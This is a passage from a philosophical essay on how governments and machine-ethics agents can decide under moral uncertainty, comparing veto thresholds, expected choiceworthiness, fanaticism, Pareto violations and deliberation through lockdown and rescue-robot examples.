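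Kaczmarek and colleagues' reply to Jenny's problem might help. They say a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both choices together, so she should let the two die and fund work against extinction. A cabinet could similarly decide on a lockdown and its compensation scheme as one package. Money is divisible even if a lockdown isn't, so the libertarian representative might give up a 20% chance of no lockdown in return for generous payments to closed businesses. But this works only if the libertarian theory accepts money as compensation for lost freedom, and some versions surely don't.

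## When no option passes, and when several do

Paying closed businesses might make a lockdown acceptable under a theory that would otherwise rule it out. If no such deal is available, every policy may fall below some theory's threshold. Suppose the government raises the social justice threshold from 15 to 25 and leaves the other two at 25 and 3.

| Option | Utilitarian (threshold 25) | Social justice (threshold 25) | Libertarian (threshold 3) | Credence that it is catastrophic |
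| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lockdown | 30, passes | 10, short by 15 | 60, passes | 0.5 |
| Partial lockdown | 50, passes | 20, short by 5 | 5, passes | 0.5 |
| Full lockdown | 20, short by 5 | 50, passes | 0, short by 3 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

Every policy now faces a veto from at least one theory, so the permissible set is empty. The government can't solve this by suspending the veto of a theory that rejects every policy, because each theory accepts at least one.

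### Choosing the least bad option

If the default is no lockdown and the government exempts it, the government gets the policy that its most credible theory ranks last. If it had named partial lockdown as the default, it would get partial lockdown. Either way, the policy depends on a default the government chose in advance, not on anything it has since learned about the scores.

The government could instead choose the policy least likely to be catastrophic, but here all three tie at 0.5. Moving 0.02 of credence from the libertarian theory to social justice would rank full lockdown first, with a 0.48 probability of catastrophe against 0.52 for the others, and moving it the other way would rank full lockdown last. The rule also doesn't account for how far each policy falls below the catastrophe threshold.

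Suppose the government chooses the policy with the smallest shortfall, weighted by credence. The totals are 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 for no lockdown, 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for partial lockdown, and 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.1 for full lockdown, so the government narrowly favors full lockdown. But if we double the libertarian scores and threshold, full lockdown's total rises to 2.7 and the government chooses partial lockdown instead. The choice therefore depends once again on the exchange rates between theories.

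The government can strike out an option if another falls short by no more on any theory and by less on at least one. This rule eliminates no lockdown, because only the social justice theory vetoes either no lockdown or partial lockdown, and it scores partial lockdown higher. The result holds however we rescale the theories. Libertarians may complain that the rule ignores a drop from 60 to 5 on their theory, but both scores are above their threshold, and it seems reasonable to limit a catastrophe before pursuing other gains. A government that uses this rule shouldn't fall back on a default that the rule has struck out.

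The rule can't decide between partial and full lockdown, because they fall short on different theories.

### Relaxing the thresholds

The government could drop thresholds one at a time, starting with the theory it finds least credible. Dropping the libertarian threshold doesn't help, since full lockdown still fails the utilitarian one. If the government drops that too, full lockdown passes. My Favourite Theory gives the same answer for much the same reason. The most credible theory keeps its veto however the options score on the others, so full lockdown would win even with a utilitarian score of −1,000.

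Lowering every threshold by the same percentage looks fairer, but the result depends on where each scale has its zero. A 20% cut gives thresholds of 20, 20 and 2.4, and partial lockdown passes. If we first add 100 to every utilitarian and libertarian score, the original thresholds for those two theories become 125 and 103, and a cut of only 4% lets full lockdown pass while partial lockdown still fails.

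A better method is to publish a second set of thresholds in advance, for use only when no policy passes the first. If these emergency thresholds were 22, 18 and 1, only partial lockdown would pass. The government would have to ask what each theory's supporters could bear if every alternative were worse, but it wouldn't have to convert one theory's points into another's. Supporters would have an incentive to set strict emergency thresholds, so these need the same checks as the originals. It's also possible that no policy would pass the emergency thresholds either.

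Risk limits are sometimes easier to relax. If every option exceeds the same theory's limit but passes all the other tests, the government can raise that limit until one option passes. It then chooses the option with the lowest risk on that theory, without comparing theories.

An empty set may also mean that a threshold is wrong. Van de Poel suggests that decision-makers aim for reflective equilibrium by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Ministers might then ask whether a social justice score of 20 really describes a catastrophe. Since they have already seen the scores, they should accept a revision only if they would also apply it to other decisions.

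### Searching for new options

All these methods take the list of options as fixed. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) argues that some apparent dilemmas, such as whether to trace infected people or respect their privacy, have creative solutions. Other dilemmas arise from earlier mistakes. A government that has cut its healthcare budget, for example, is more likely to face impossible choices in a pandemic.

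*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* (2021) describes two ways engineers can look for a solution when no design meets the minimum threshold for every value. They can re-specify a value by changing the concrete requirements they derived from it, or they can innovate. After the roof of a Dutch football stadium partly collapsed because its designers had relied on computer models, investigators recommended wind tunnel tests for future designs. Such tests are slow and expensive, but engineers could use computer models to rule out the riskier designs and test only the few that remained. This would save money without lowering the standard of safety.

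Thresholds help in such a search because they show how much a new option has to improve. Partial lockdown needs 5 more points on social justice, and it could lose 25 on the utilitarian theory and 2 on the libertarian one without failing either test. Ministers could therefore add free food deliveries and paid sick leave for people who live with someone vulnerable. If the new package scored 45, 28 and 4, it would pass all three tests.

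The virus spreads during the search, though, so the government still needs a temporary policy. This is perhaps the best use for a default. The government should set a deadline for the search, since a temporary policy can easily become permanent.

### A filter for conflicting obligations

Designers of software agents meet the same problem when they make an agent check its actions against several moral requirements. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. Its two moral rules are to wait if someone is on the bridge, because crossing would push them into the water, and to rescue anyone who is drowning. A filter removes every move that doesn't fit the agent's obligations, and the agent chooses among the rest.

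Sometimes a person on the bridge stands between the agent and a drowning person. Moving towards the drowning person breaks the first rule, and any other move breaks the second, so no move satisfies both. The agent then looks for sets of obligations that it can meet together and finds two, one containing only the duty to wait and the other only the duty to rescue. Unless it has learned which duty has priority, it picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the filter blocks only the step onto the bridge.

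Afterwards, a "moral judge" (a person or a program) may tell the agent that it should have carried out the rescue because someone was drowning. The agent then ranks rescuing above waiting in future conflicts. In effect, it learns from cases which requirements should give way first. This is only an analogy to moral uncertainty, because the rules represent moral reasons rather than rival theories, and the agent has no credences.

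Dargasz (2025) built and tested such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. One neural network learned to deliver packages, another learned to rescue people, and a third estimated the risk of pushing someone off the bridge. The filter blocked a move if the estimated risk was above 0.8. A program acted as the judge and taught the agent to put rescue first.

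In 1,000 test runs, the agent delivered every package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued them every time. It detected a conflict between its duties in 44 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in 44, always when the rescue took priority.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that had learned to maximise a single weighted total of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. This second agent also delivered every package and made every necessary rescue, but pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

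That result seems to clearly favor trading values off, but Dargasz replies that the second agent had learned exactly how long a person took to drown in the simulation, which it couldn't rely on elsewhere. This is a fair point, but a fixed ranking has trouble with uncertainty too. Dargasz also tested the first agent in a version where a collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone in and the drowning person had a fixed chance of dying at each step. Every run began with the two duties in conflict.

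| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues in 1,000 runs | People pushed off the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

In the second row, the agent still rushed across the bridge, even though it pushed more people in than it reached in time. The ranking did not account for whether the rescue was likely to succeed.

Dargasz proposes two remedies but implements neither. One is to count a rescue as good enough if its expected success is above a threshold. Waiting briefly and then rescuing could then satisfy both duties, but the agent might report that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue while onlookers saw it standing still. The other remedy uses the threshold to rank the duties. Not pushing anyone comes first if the agent would still have a good enough chance of making the rescue. Otherwise, the rescue comes first. This makes the threshold an explicit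 part of the agent's reasons. Dargasz calls such thresholds "ethical hyper-parameters" and argues that programmers shouldn't set them on their own, because setting them is a moral choice.

### A planner that minimises objections

Some planning programs test each plan against a fixed moral requirement and return nothing if every plan fails. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid this by comparing plans with each other. Their method is based on Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which a decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible. For example, someone offered either an apple or a coin toss that could win a holiday can defend choosing the toss even after losing it, but would find it harder to defend taking the apple.

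The planner works as follows:

1. For each plan, list the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. An outcome of plan A raises an objection to an outcome of plan B if, on some theory, it is better and plan A also had the better expected result beforehand.
3. Cancel the objection if a theory with higher priority prefers plan B.
4. Multiply the number of objections to each outcome by its probability, and add up the results to get the plan's "non-acceptability".
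5. Choose the plan with the lowest total, even if no plan scores zero.

Kolker and colleagues tested this on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some at home, and a new supply will arrive in 200 minutes. Every ten minutes without insulin carries a 60% chance of death for Hal and a 10% chance for Carla. Hal can wait, or he can go to Carla's house and take hers, perhaps leaving money. One theory values only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

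| Theories and their priority | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equally ranked ban on stealing | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare equal to a ban on stealing without compensation, Carla's welfare lower | Take it and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 |

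Someone could still object in the runs that score zero. When Carla's welfare comes first, the planner cancels every objection made on Hal's behalf, so it won't put Carla at even a small risk to improve Hal's chances. A government that relaxed its thresholds in a strict order would have the same problem. Kolker and colleagues say compensation partly reduces the non-acceptability, but the last run also gives Carla's welfare a lower priority, so compensation may not explain the whole difference.

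With equal priorities, the planner counts objections without measuring how serious they are. In the lockdown case, where each policy has one certain outcome, there are three objections to no lockdown, two to partial lockdown and four to full lockdown, so the planner selects partial lockdown. In cases like this, it counts how many alternatives each theory ranks above each option, which is a Borda count without credences. As with any Borda count, the result depends on which alternatives are listed.

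An earlier version of the method, from 2023, recorded only whether an outcome faced any objection. Kolker and colleagues tried it on a library system that could help a student pass an exam by recommending a book that all the other students had borrowed. Recommending the book would break a rule against misusing the other students' data, so every outcome of that option faced an objection and its acceptability was 0. Saying nothing had an acceptability of 0.3, the chance that the student would pass anyway, so the system said nothing. It would have done the same if the book had been equally likely to save the student's life, because the method considered the chance of a better outcome but not how much better it was.

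### Choosing among several permissible options

When several options pass, none is catastrophic, but the choice between them can still matter a lot. Suppose the thresholds are back at 25, 15 and 3, and the government is considering four versions of a partial lockdown. The badly organised version has the same scores as before, and the scores for the other two versions are also illustrative.

| Version of partial lockdown | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (credence 0.5) | Libertarian (credence 0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
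| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Stricter | 26 | 32 | 3 | 24.4 |
| With regional exemptions | 40 | 16 | 40 | 28 |
| Badly organised | 26 | 16 | 4 | 16.6 |

All four pass. MEC selects the version with regional exemptions, My Favourite Theory selects the stricter one, and free choice allows any of them.

Using MEC at this stage fits a view described in *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts*, on which we may trade a moral value off only above its threshold. But it also makes the choice depend on the exchange rates again. If we halve the libertarian scores and threshold, all four versions still pass, but the ordinary one now scores highest, with 25.5 against 24 for the version with exemptions. Because the thresholds have already ruled out the intolerable options, a badly chosen scale can only lead the government to pick a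 different tolerable one.

They don't prevent fanaticism among the permissible options, though. A theory with credence 0.01 would fall below a floor of 0.1 and have no veto. But if it scored the stricter lockdown at 1,000 and the others at 0, it would add 10 to the stricter lockdown's total, enough to make that option win. The government could avoid this by also excluding theories below the floor from the sum.

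**My Favourite Theory** needs no exchange rates, but it ignores what is at stake on the other theories. The thresholds remove its worst results, since it can no longer select an option that is monstrous according to another theory above the floor. But it tends to select options that only just pass, so the exact position of a threshold matters more under this rule. The stricter lockdown is one point above the utilitarian threshold and exactly at the libertarian one. If the libertarian threshold were 4, the stricter lockdown would fail and the rule would select the ordinary one. The splitting problem also returns, because the rule would also select the ordinary lockdown if the government divided social justice into two equal versions.

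**Free choice** avoids both problems and lets the government consider cost, public support or ease of enforcement. Similarly, Dargasz's agent picks whichever move allowed by its filter best helps it deliver the package. But free choice also lets the government pick the badly organised lockdown, with its pointless losses. The government should therefore first remove any option that is worse than another on at least one theory and no better on the rest. This needs no exchange rates and leaves three versions.

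Stricter tests leave the agent fewer options to choose from. In another of Dargasz's simulations, someone was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could take the shortest route to them or a slightly longer one that passed its delivery point. It took the shortest because it treated anything less than the fastest rescue as a failure of duty. With a threshold for a good enough rescue, both routes would have been permissible, and the agent could have delivered its package on the way.

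A decision procedure can also consider non-moral costs too early. Kolker and colleagues' planner can discard every plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget, then choose the least objectionable of the remaining plans, breaking ties by lowest expected cost. Using cost to break ties is harmless, but applying the budget first could eliminate the only plan that isn't catastrophic under any theory. A government that wants its catastrophe thresholds to constrain its spending should apply them before the budget.

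## Checking the rule for known failures

A government that has settled all these steps should test the finished rule on cases where other rules have failed. Most of the cases below come from arguments against MEC or My Favourite Theory, but versions of them can also cause problems for a rule built on vetoes.

### Fanaticism in MEC

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) gives a simple case in which a theory that is almost certainly false determines the choice under MEC.

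| Option | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

MEC selects B, although the person is 99.999% sure that A is better. Infinite stakes cause a worse problem, because an open-minded person may have a little credence in a theory on which an option is infinitely good and a little in another on which it is infinitely bad. The option's expected score is then undefined, and if this is true of every option, MEC can't be used to choose between them.

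MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs cause the same problem in ordinary decision theory, so whatever solves it there should also solve it under moral uncertainty. Baker doubts this and goes through the likely solutions.

One option is to put an upper limit on value. A rational person's own preferences may have such a limit, but some moral theories don't. Under total utilitarianism, each happy person we add improves the world as much as the last. Anyone with some credence in that theory therefore has an unlimited scale of value in their calculation.

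Another response is to be cautious about risk by converting the scores into a quantity that levels off. Baker uses a function that hardly changes small scores but never rises above 100. The million becomes 100, B's expected value drops to about 5, and A wins. But suppose one theory, with credence 0.49, scores option C at 100,000 and option D at 0, while another, with credence 0.51, scores C at 0 and D at 10,000. Both large scores become 100, so the rule selects D even though the stakes are ten times larger under the theory that favors C. A person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether this much caution is appropriate. If they weigh that doubt by its stakes too, the fanatical theory regains its influence.

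We could instead leave out theories that we know to be false. We may well know that a mugger who promises us astronomical rewards for our wallet is lying, but Baker thinks we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Baker's examples are absolute prohibitions and longtermism, which holds, roughly, that many of our choices matter enormously because of their effects on the distant future. Amplified theories, which copy another theory's verdicts and reasoning but multiply everything at stake, are also hard to find evidence against, because they agree with the original theory about every case.

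The remaining defence is to rescale all the theories to the same spread, as variance voting does. Baker objects that this removes real differences in stakes. If someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and in Dudeism, a mock religion that teaches people to take it easy, rescaling gives them as much reason to go bowling as to save lives.

A supporter of MEC could accept fanaticism. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* defends this position in ordinary decision theory, while admitting that few philosophers hold it. But its implications are hard to accept. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that a fanatic must prefer any chance of infinite value to any certain finite good, and so should spend their life looking for tiny differences in those chances. Baker adds that a fanatical supporter of MEC would study comparative religion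 and mysticism in search of the theory with the highest stakes.

### A formal test and a rescue robot

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) define the charge of fanaticism in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning building that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left room because the expected number of people saved there is two. A deontological theory favours the right room because someone there is in plain sight and in immediate danger.

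| Option | Utilitarian (credence 0.99) | Deontological (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Each credence represents the share of the public that supports that theory. MEC sends the robot to the right room, against the view of 99% of the public.

A low-credence theory can sometimes reasonably settle a decision, for example by breaking a tie, so Szabo and colleagues count a rule as fanatical only if this can always happen. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that determine the ranking, even though the original theories would have ranked the options differently. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is *k*-fanatical however small *k* is. They prove that MEC and maximin are both Pascalian.

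They also propose two rules that do better. The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end removes the deontological scores here, so the robot goes left. This rule resists fanaticism by theories whose total credence is no higher than the share trimmed. The other rule compares the options' median scores, weighted by credence, and is never fanatical. But a theory with a credence above 0.5 then decides the result alone, however high the stakes are under the other theories. Szabo and colleagues suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is the best compromise.

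### Fanaticism in vetoes

A veto without a credence floor fails this test. Suppose the robot's deontological threshold is −5,000 and its utilitarian threshold is −10. Only the left room falls below a threshold, so the robot again goes right because of a theory with credence 0.01.

The lockdown case is worse. Without a floor, an adviser's new theory, with credence 0.01, ruled out closing any shop and so left nothing permissible. If the ministers' default is not to lock down, they must then follow it because of a theory they think is 99% likely to be false, even though the default is catastrophic according to a theory they think is about 50% likely to be true.

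Under MEC, the new theory, with credence 0.01, would have to score no lockdown more than 495 points above full lockdown to reverse the order of those two policies. With credence 0.0001, the gap would have to be almost 50,000 points. With a veto, the theory could rule out a policy at any credence above zero by scoring it slightly below the threshold.

Vetoes are fanatical only in response to extreme pessimism. Szabo and colleagues note that maximin responds to extreme pessimists but not to extreme optimists, and the same is true of vetoes. A theory on which closing the shops leads to paradise has no influence on the permissible set, while one on which it leads to hell does. But different theories can predict hell from opposite policies. An open-minded government will have some tiny credence in a theory that rejects almost any given policy as catastrophic, so a rule with no minimum credence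 for a veto will tend to rule out everything and return the default.

The best reply is to adopt a floor or a limit on total credence. With a floor of 0.1, for example, partial lockdown is permissible again, but a theory with credence 0.09 couldn't veto even an option that leads to human extinction.

Vetoes do have one clear advantage over MEC. Suppose ministers give 0.001 credence to utilitarianism with all its scores multiplied by a million. Under MEC, this adds 50,000 points to partial lockdown, 30,000 to no lockdown and 20,000 to full lockdown, so partial lockdown wins. Yet, as Gustafsson observes, the usual arguments for utilitarianism give us no reason to prefer one size of stakes to another, which makes any credence in the amplified version arbitrary. Under the exclusion procedure, the threshold grows by the same factor as the scores. The amplified theory vetoes exactly what the original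 vetoes, so it doesn't matter how ministers divide their credence between the two, provided they use a limit on the total. (A separate floor for each theory would bring back the splitting problem.)

### Insensitivity to stakes

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes fanaticism, or "swamping", and sensitivity to stakes as two aspects of the same thing. We wear seatbelts although we probably won't crash, because a crash would be so bad. A rule that never lets a large stake outweigh a low probability can't explain why this is sensible. The exclusion procedure resists swamping by ignoring most information about stakes, which causes problems on both sides of a threshold.

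This example uses the original thresholds of 25, 15 and 3, and two new policies with illustrative scores. The first combines a partial lockdown with vaccine research that would also protect people from many future viruses but takes a few nurses away from care homes. The second is a compulsory vaccination programme.

| Option | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (credence 0.5) | Libertarian (credence 0.2) | Result |
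| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | permissible |
| Partial lockdown with research | 5,000 | 19 | 5 | permissible |
| Compulsory vaccination | 5,000 | 80 | 2 | removed |

The rule allows the government to choose the ordinary lockdown over the one with research, giving up 4,950 utilitarian points for a single point of social justice. If the government uses My Favourite Theory within the permissible set, it must choose the ordinary lockdown. A defender can say that thresholds are meant to exclude catastrophes, not to count gains like this one. Using MEC for the final choice would count the gain, with expected scores of 1,510.5 for the lockdown with research and 26 for the ordinary one. This reintroduces exchange rates, but only among tolerable policies.

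The rule's verdict on compulsory vaccination is harder to defend. Compulsory vaccination is far better than ordinary partial lockdown on two theories with a combined credence of 0.8, but the government must reject it because it falls one point short of the threshold on the third, the libertarian theory. A defender might say that forcing an injection on people really is catastrophic on that theory, and that we wouldn't expect benefits to make up for a catastrophe. That is a fair answer if the threshold is in the right place, but the defender would have to give it however large the benefits were, even if the utilitarian score were five billion.

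A limit on the total credence that an option is catastrophic helps here. The programme is catastrophic only under the libertarian theory, which has a credence of 0.2. A limit of 0.25 would therefore permit the programme and still exclude no lockdown and full lockdown, which are at 0.5 each. But it would also permit the programme if its libertarian score were −1,000,000. The government could add a stricter limit for graver catastrophes, such as 0.05 for scores far below a threshold, much as it could set several risk limits for each theory. It would then have to set and justify a second threshold for every theory.

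Makins proposes a different remedy that keeps MEC's arithmetic but changes its inputs. People should use how much they would want an option if they supposed a theory to be true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. In Makins's example, a lottery winner has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that favours relatives. Under the first theory, a malaria charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. Under the second, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. MEC therefore gives the charity 424 and the family 40. But even someone who supposed the impartial theory to be true might not want to help the charity a hundred times as much as their family, since people also care about things other than morality. If their desires differed less sharply, a theory with extreme scores wouldn't automatically outweigh the others.

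This avoids comparing the theories' own scales, because all the numbers measure one person's desires. It also lets people escape a demanding theory by not caring much about it. Makins accepts that such people may deserve moral criticism, and claims only that they are choosing sensible means to their ends. That limit is reasonable for a theory of individual rationality, but a government can't justify a policy by saying it cares little about whether the policy is unjust.

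### Choices over time

A rule can look sensible at each step and still lead to a bad outcome. Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory concerns someone with credence 0.5 in each of two theories. They know that a new philosophy paper contains a strong argument for one of the theories, but they don't know which one. Reading the paper will raise their credence in that theory to, say, 0.6 and lower their credence in the other to 0.4. They will then choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a risky one, which scores 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other.

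My Favourite Theory selects the risky option whatever the paper argues. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance beforehand that the paper supports it, so the expected score of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe option scores 4. The calculation is the same for the second theory. My Favourite Theory therefore leads the person to follow a plan that is worse on both theories, and this conclusion doesn't require comparing the theories' scales.

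The paper's contents affect which options the person faces, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gives a longer version without this feature. The Borda count, My Favourite Option and variance voting fail in the same way. MEC doesn't, as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed. Gustafsson also argues that no rule can do better without comparing theories. If all we can say is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible, it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible one.

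Thresholds add some information by showing which low scores are catastrophic. Whether this is enough depends on where the government sets the thresholds and the floor. The table uses the same threshold for both theories, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Threshold | Floor | Permissible after reading the paper | Expected score, on each theory, of taking the risky option whenever it is permitted |
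| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | Safe | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Safe, risky | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Safe, risky | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | Risky | 3.4 |

In the top row, the less credible theory's veto rules out the risky option, so the problem disappears. In the second row, nothing is catastrophic, so the procedure allows the worse plan without requiring it. The third row is more worrying because the less credible theory falls below the floor and loses its veto, so the person may follow a plan with a 40% chance of catastrophe on each theory, although another plan has none.

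In the bottom row, the procedure requires the risky plan, which is worse because its expected score is lower on both theories. The safe option's score of 4 is now below the threshold, and only the more credible theory may veto. A defender can point out that the risky plan lowers the chance of catastrophe on each theory from 100% to 40%, but anyone who cares about more than avoiding catastrophes has reason to object.

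The procedure can also go wrong when every outcome is certain. If all four of Ursula's options are above the absolute thresholds, she is free to make each of the swaps that take her from A to A′, even though all her theories rank A′ below A. The thresholds never force her to make these swaps. Removing options that are worse on every theory doesn't prevent them, because no single swap takes her to an option that all her theories rank below the one she has.

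The natural reply is to test whole plans instead of single choices. The government would decide in advance what to do after each possible piece of news, and reject any plan that is worse than another on every theory. Gustafsson objects that sticking to a plan in this way means ignoring new moral evidence, and that it gives special importance to the moment when the plan was made. The first objection seems weaker against a plan that already covers each kind of evidence. The second is a difficulty for individuals, but less so for governments, which have reasons such as public trust to keep to announced plans. Using MEC for the final choice would also prevent the worse plan in the second and third rows, since the safe option's expected score of 4 beats 3.4, but not in the bottom row, where the veto has already removed the safe option.

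### When every theory agrees

If every theory ranks one option above another, a rule for moral uncertainty should presumably do the same. This is the weak Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that MEC can violate it when credences depend on the context.

In the example, a robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which acts are judged by their consequences. It has credence 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows moral rules where there are any and calculates consequences where there aren't. The left room scores higher under both theories.

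The robot's computer is too weak to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of any evaluation that relies on such predictions. They multiply the theory's credence for that option by 0.1, then rescale the option's credences to add up to 1. Both theories rely on predictions for the left room, so their credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism can use a simple rule about saving lives instead, so its credence rises from 0.4 to about 0.87.

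| Option | Act utilitarian score (adjusted credence) | Two-level utilitarian score (adjusted credence) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left room | 1 (0.6) | 4 (0.4) | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 (0.13) | 3 (0.87) | 2.61 |

MEC now selects the right room, although both theories prefer the left. With the original credences, the right room would have scored only 1.2.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern seen within separate groups reverses when we combine the groups. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female applicants, although most of its largest departments admitted a larger share of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the left room does better on each theory, but more of the right room's weight falls on the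 theory that gives high scores. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't really a problem, and that people who combine moral views should rethink the principle.

The Berkeley comparison explains the arithmetic well but doesn't seem to justify the choice. Berkeley's figures describe different groups of applicants, and it isn't strange for those groups to apply to departments in different proportions. But the robot has one decision to make, and whichever theory is right about one room is right about the other. Its doubts about the blockade are about the facts, so they belong in the probabilities of the outcomes, not in its credence that a theory is true.

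With fixed credences and thresholds, the exclusion procedure never excludes an option while permitting another that every theory ranks lower, because if the worse option reaches every threshold, so does the better one. Credences that vary by option would break this guarantee. Suppose both thresholds are 2 and the credence floor is 0.2. Act utilitarianism scores both rooms below 2, but its credence is above the floor only for the left room. Its low score therefore excludes only the left room, and the robot must choose the right room, which both theories rank lower. Using one credence for each theory throughout a decision prevents this.

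### Giving reasons in public

Van de Poel adds a test of how a government explains its choice. A decision is strongly justified if it is objectively right and the decision-maker can give the right reasons for it. Nobody can promise this under moral uncertainty, but van de Poel thinks people who impose risks on others should at least offer a weak justification, by citing the moral reasons behind the decision and explaining why they believe those reasons support it on balance. "These risks are acceptable because people have consented to them" has the right form, whether or not it is true, but "This option had the highest expected choiceworthiness" doesn't, because it cites no moral reason.

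A supporter of MEC might answer that we accept procedural justifications elsewhere. For example, a law can be legitimate because a parliament passed it, even if its supporters had different reasons. Van de Poel replies that democratic procedures have an authority that MEC lacks, since MEC describes a single decision-maker consulting their own credences. The supporter might also say that making the right decision matters more than explaining it. Van de Poel doubts that MEC makes right decisions more likely, and adds that other ways of taking moral uncertainty seriously don't have this drawback.

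MEC is a little less opaque than this suggests. In the lockdown case, 25 of full lockdown's 31 points come from the social justice theory, so ministers could say they acted mainly to protect the most vulnerable. On van de Poel's view, those points still mix the strength of the reasons with the government's confidence in the theory. Ministers could publish the two numbers separately, but they would still struggle to explain why a point of social justice is worth the same as a point of liberty.

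A veto passes this test more easily, because people can understand and dispute the reasons behind it. The explanation becomes awkward when the theory behind the veto has little support. A government that rejected compulsory vaccination would have to tell people that it did so because of a theory it considers 80% likely to be false. It could say that it won't take a one-in-five chance of doing something catastrophic. That is a respectable reason, but it is more about moral risk than liberty. If ministers then use MEC to choose within the permissible set, they owe people an explanation of that choice too.

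### Deliberation instead of a rule

In the lockdown case, each of the three policies is selected by at least one of the rules that van de Poel examines. Van de Poel concludes that the problem is looking for a rule at all, and prefers deliberation that draws on all the theories and aims for reflective equilibrium.

Part of the argument is that credences leave out some of what moral uncertainty involves. Being unsure can itself create new reasons, for example to find out more before deciding, take extra precautions, or choose a policy that can be changed later. It can also call for new norms. Many principles about risk, such as informed consent, tell people how to act when they don't know what will happen, and similar principles may exist for when they don't know what is right. A deontologist might find these more natural than calculating with probabilities.

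Deliberation is much harder to test than a rule, which we can check for fanaticism because it gives a definite answer in every case. Two cabinets could deliberate carefully about the same pandemic, reach opposite decisions, and each give coherent reasons. Ministers who had already made up their minds could also use deliberation to make their decision look reasoned, which is harder to do with thresholds published in advance. Van de Poel admits that he has not worked out a full alternative.

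The two approaches can work together. Van de Poel accepts that looking for scenarios acceptable on every credible theory may turn up several or none, and that decision theory might then help. If there are none, the decision-maker may conclude that the risk shouldn't be taken or, where a decision is unavoidable, look for the least unacceptable scenario. Deliberation can also improve the list of options before anyone applies a rule. A lockdown with a review every two weeks might be better than all three of the original policies, but no rule could select it until somebody had added it to the list.
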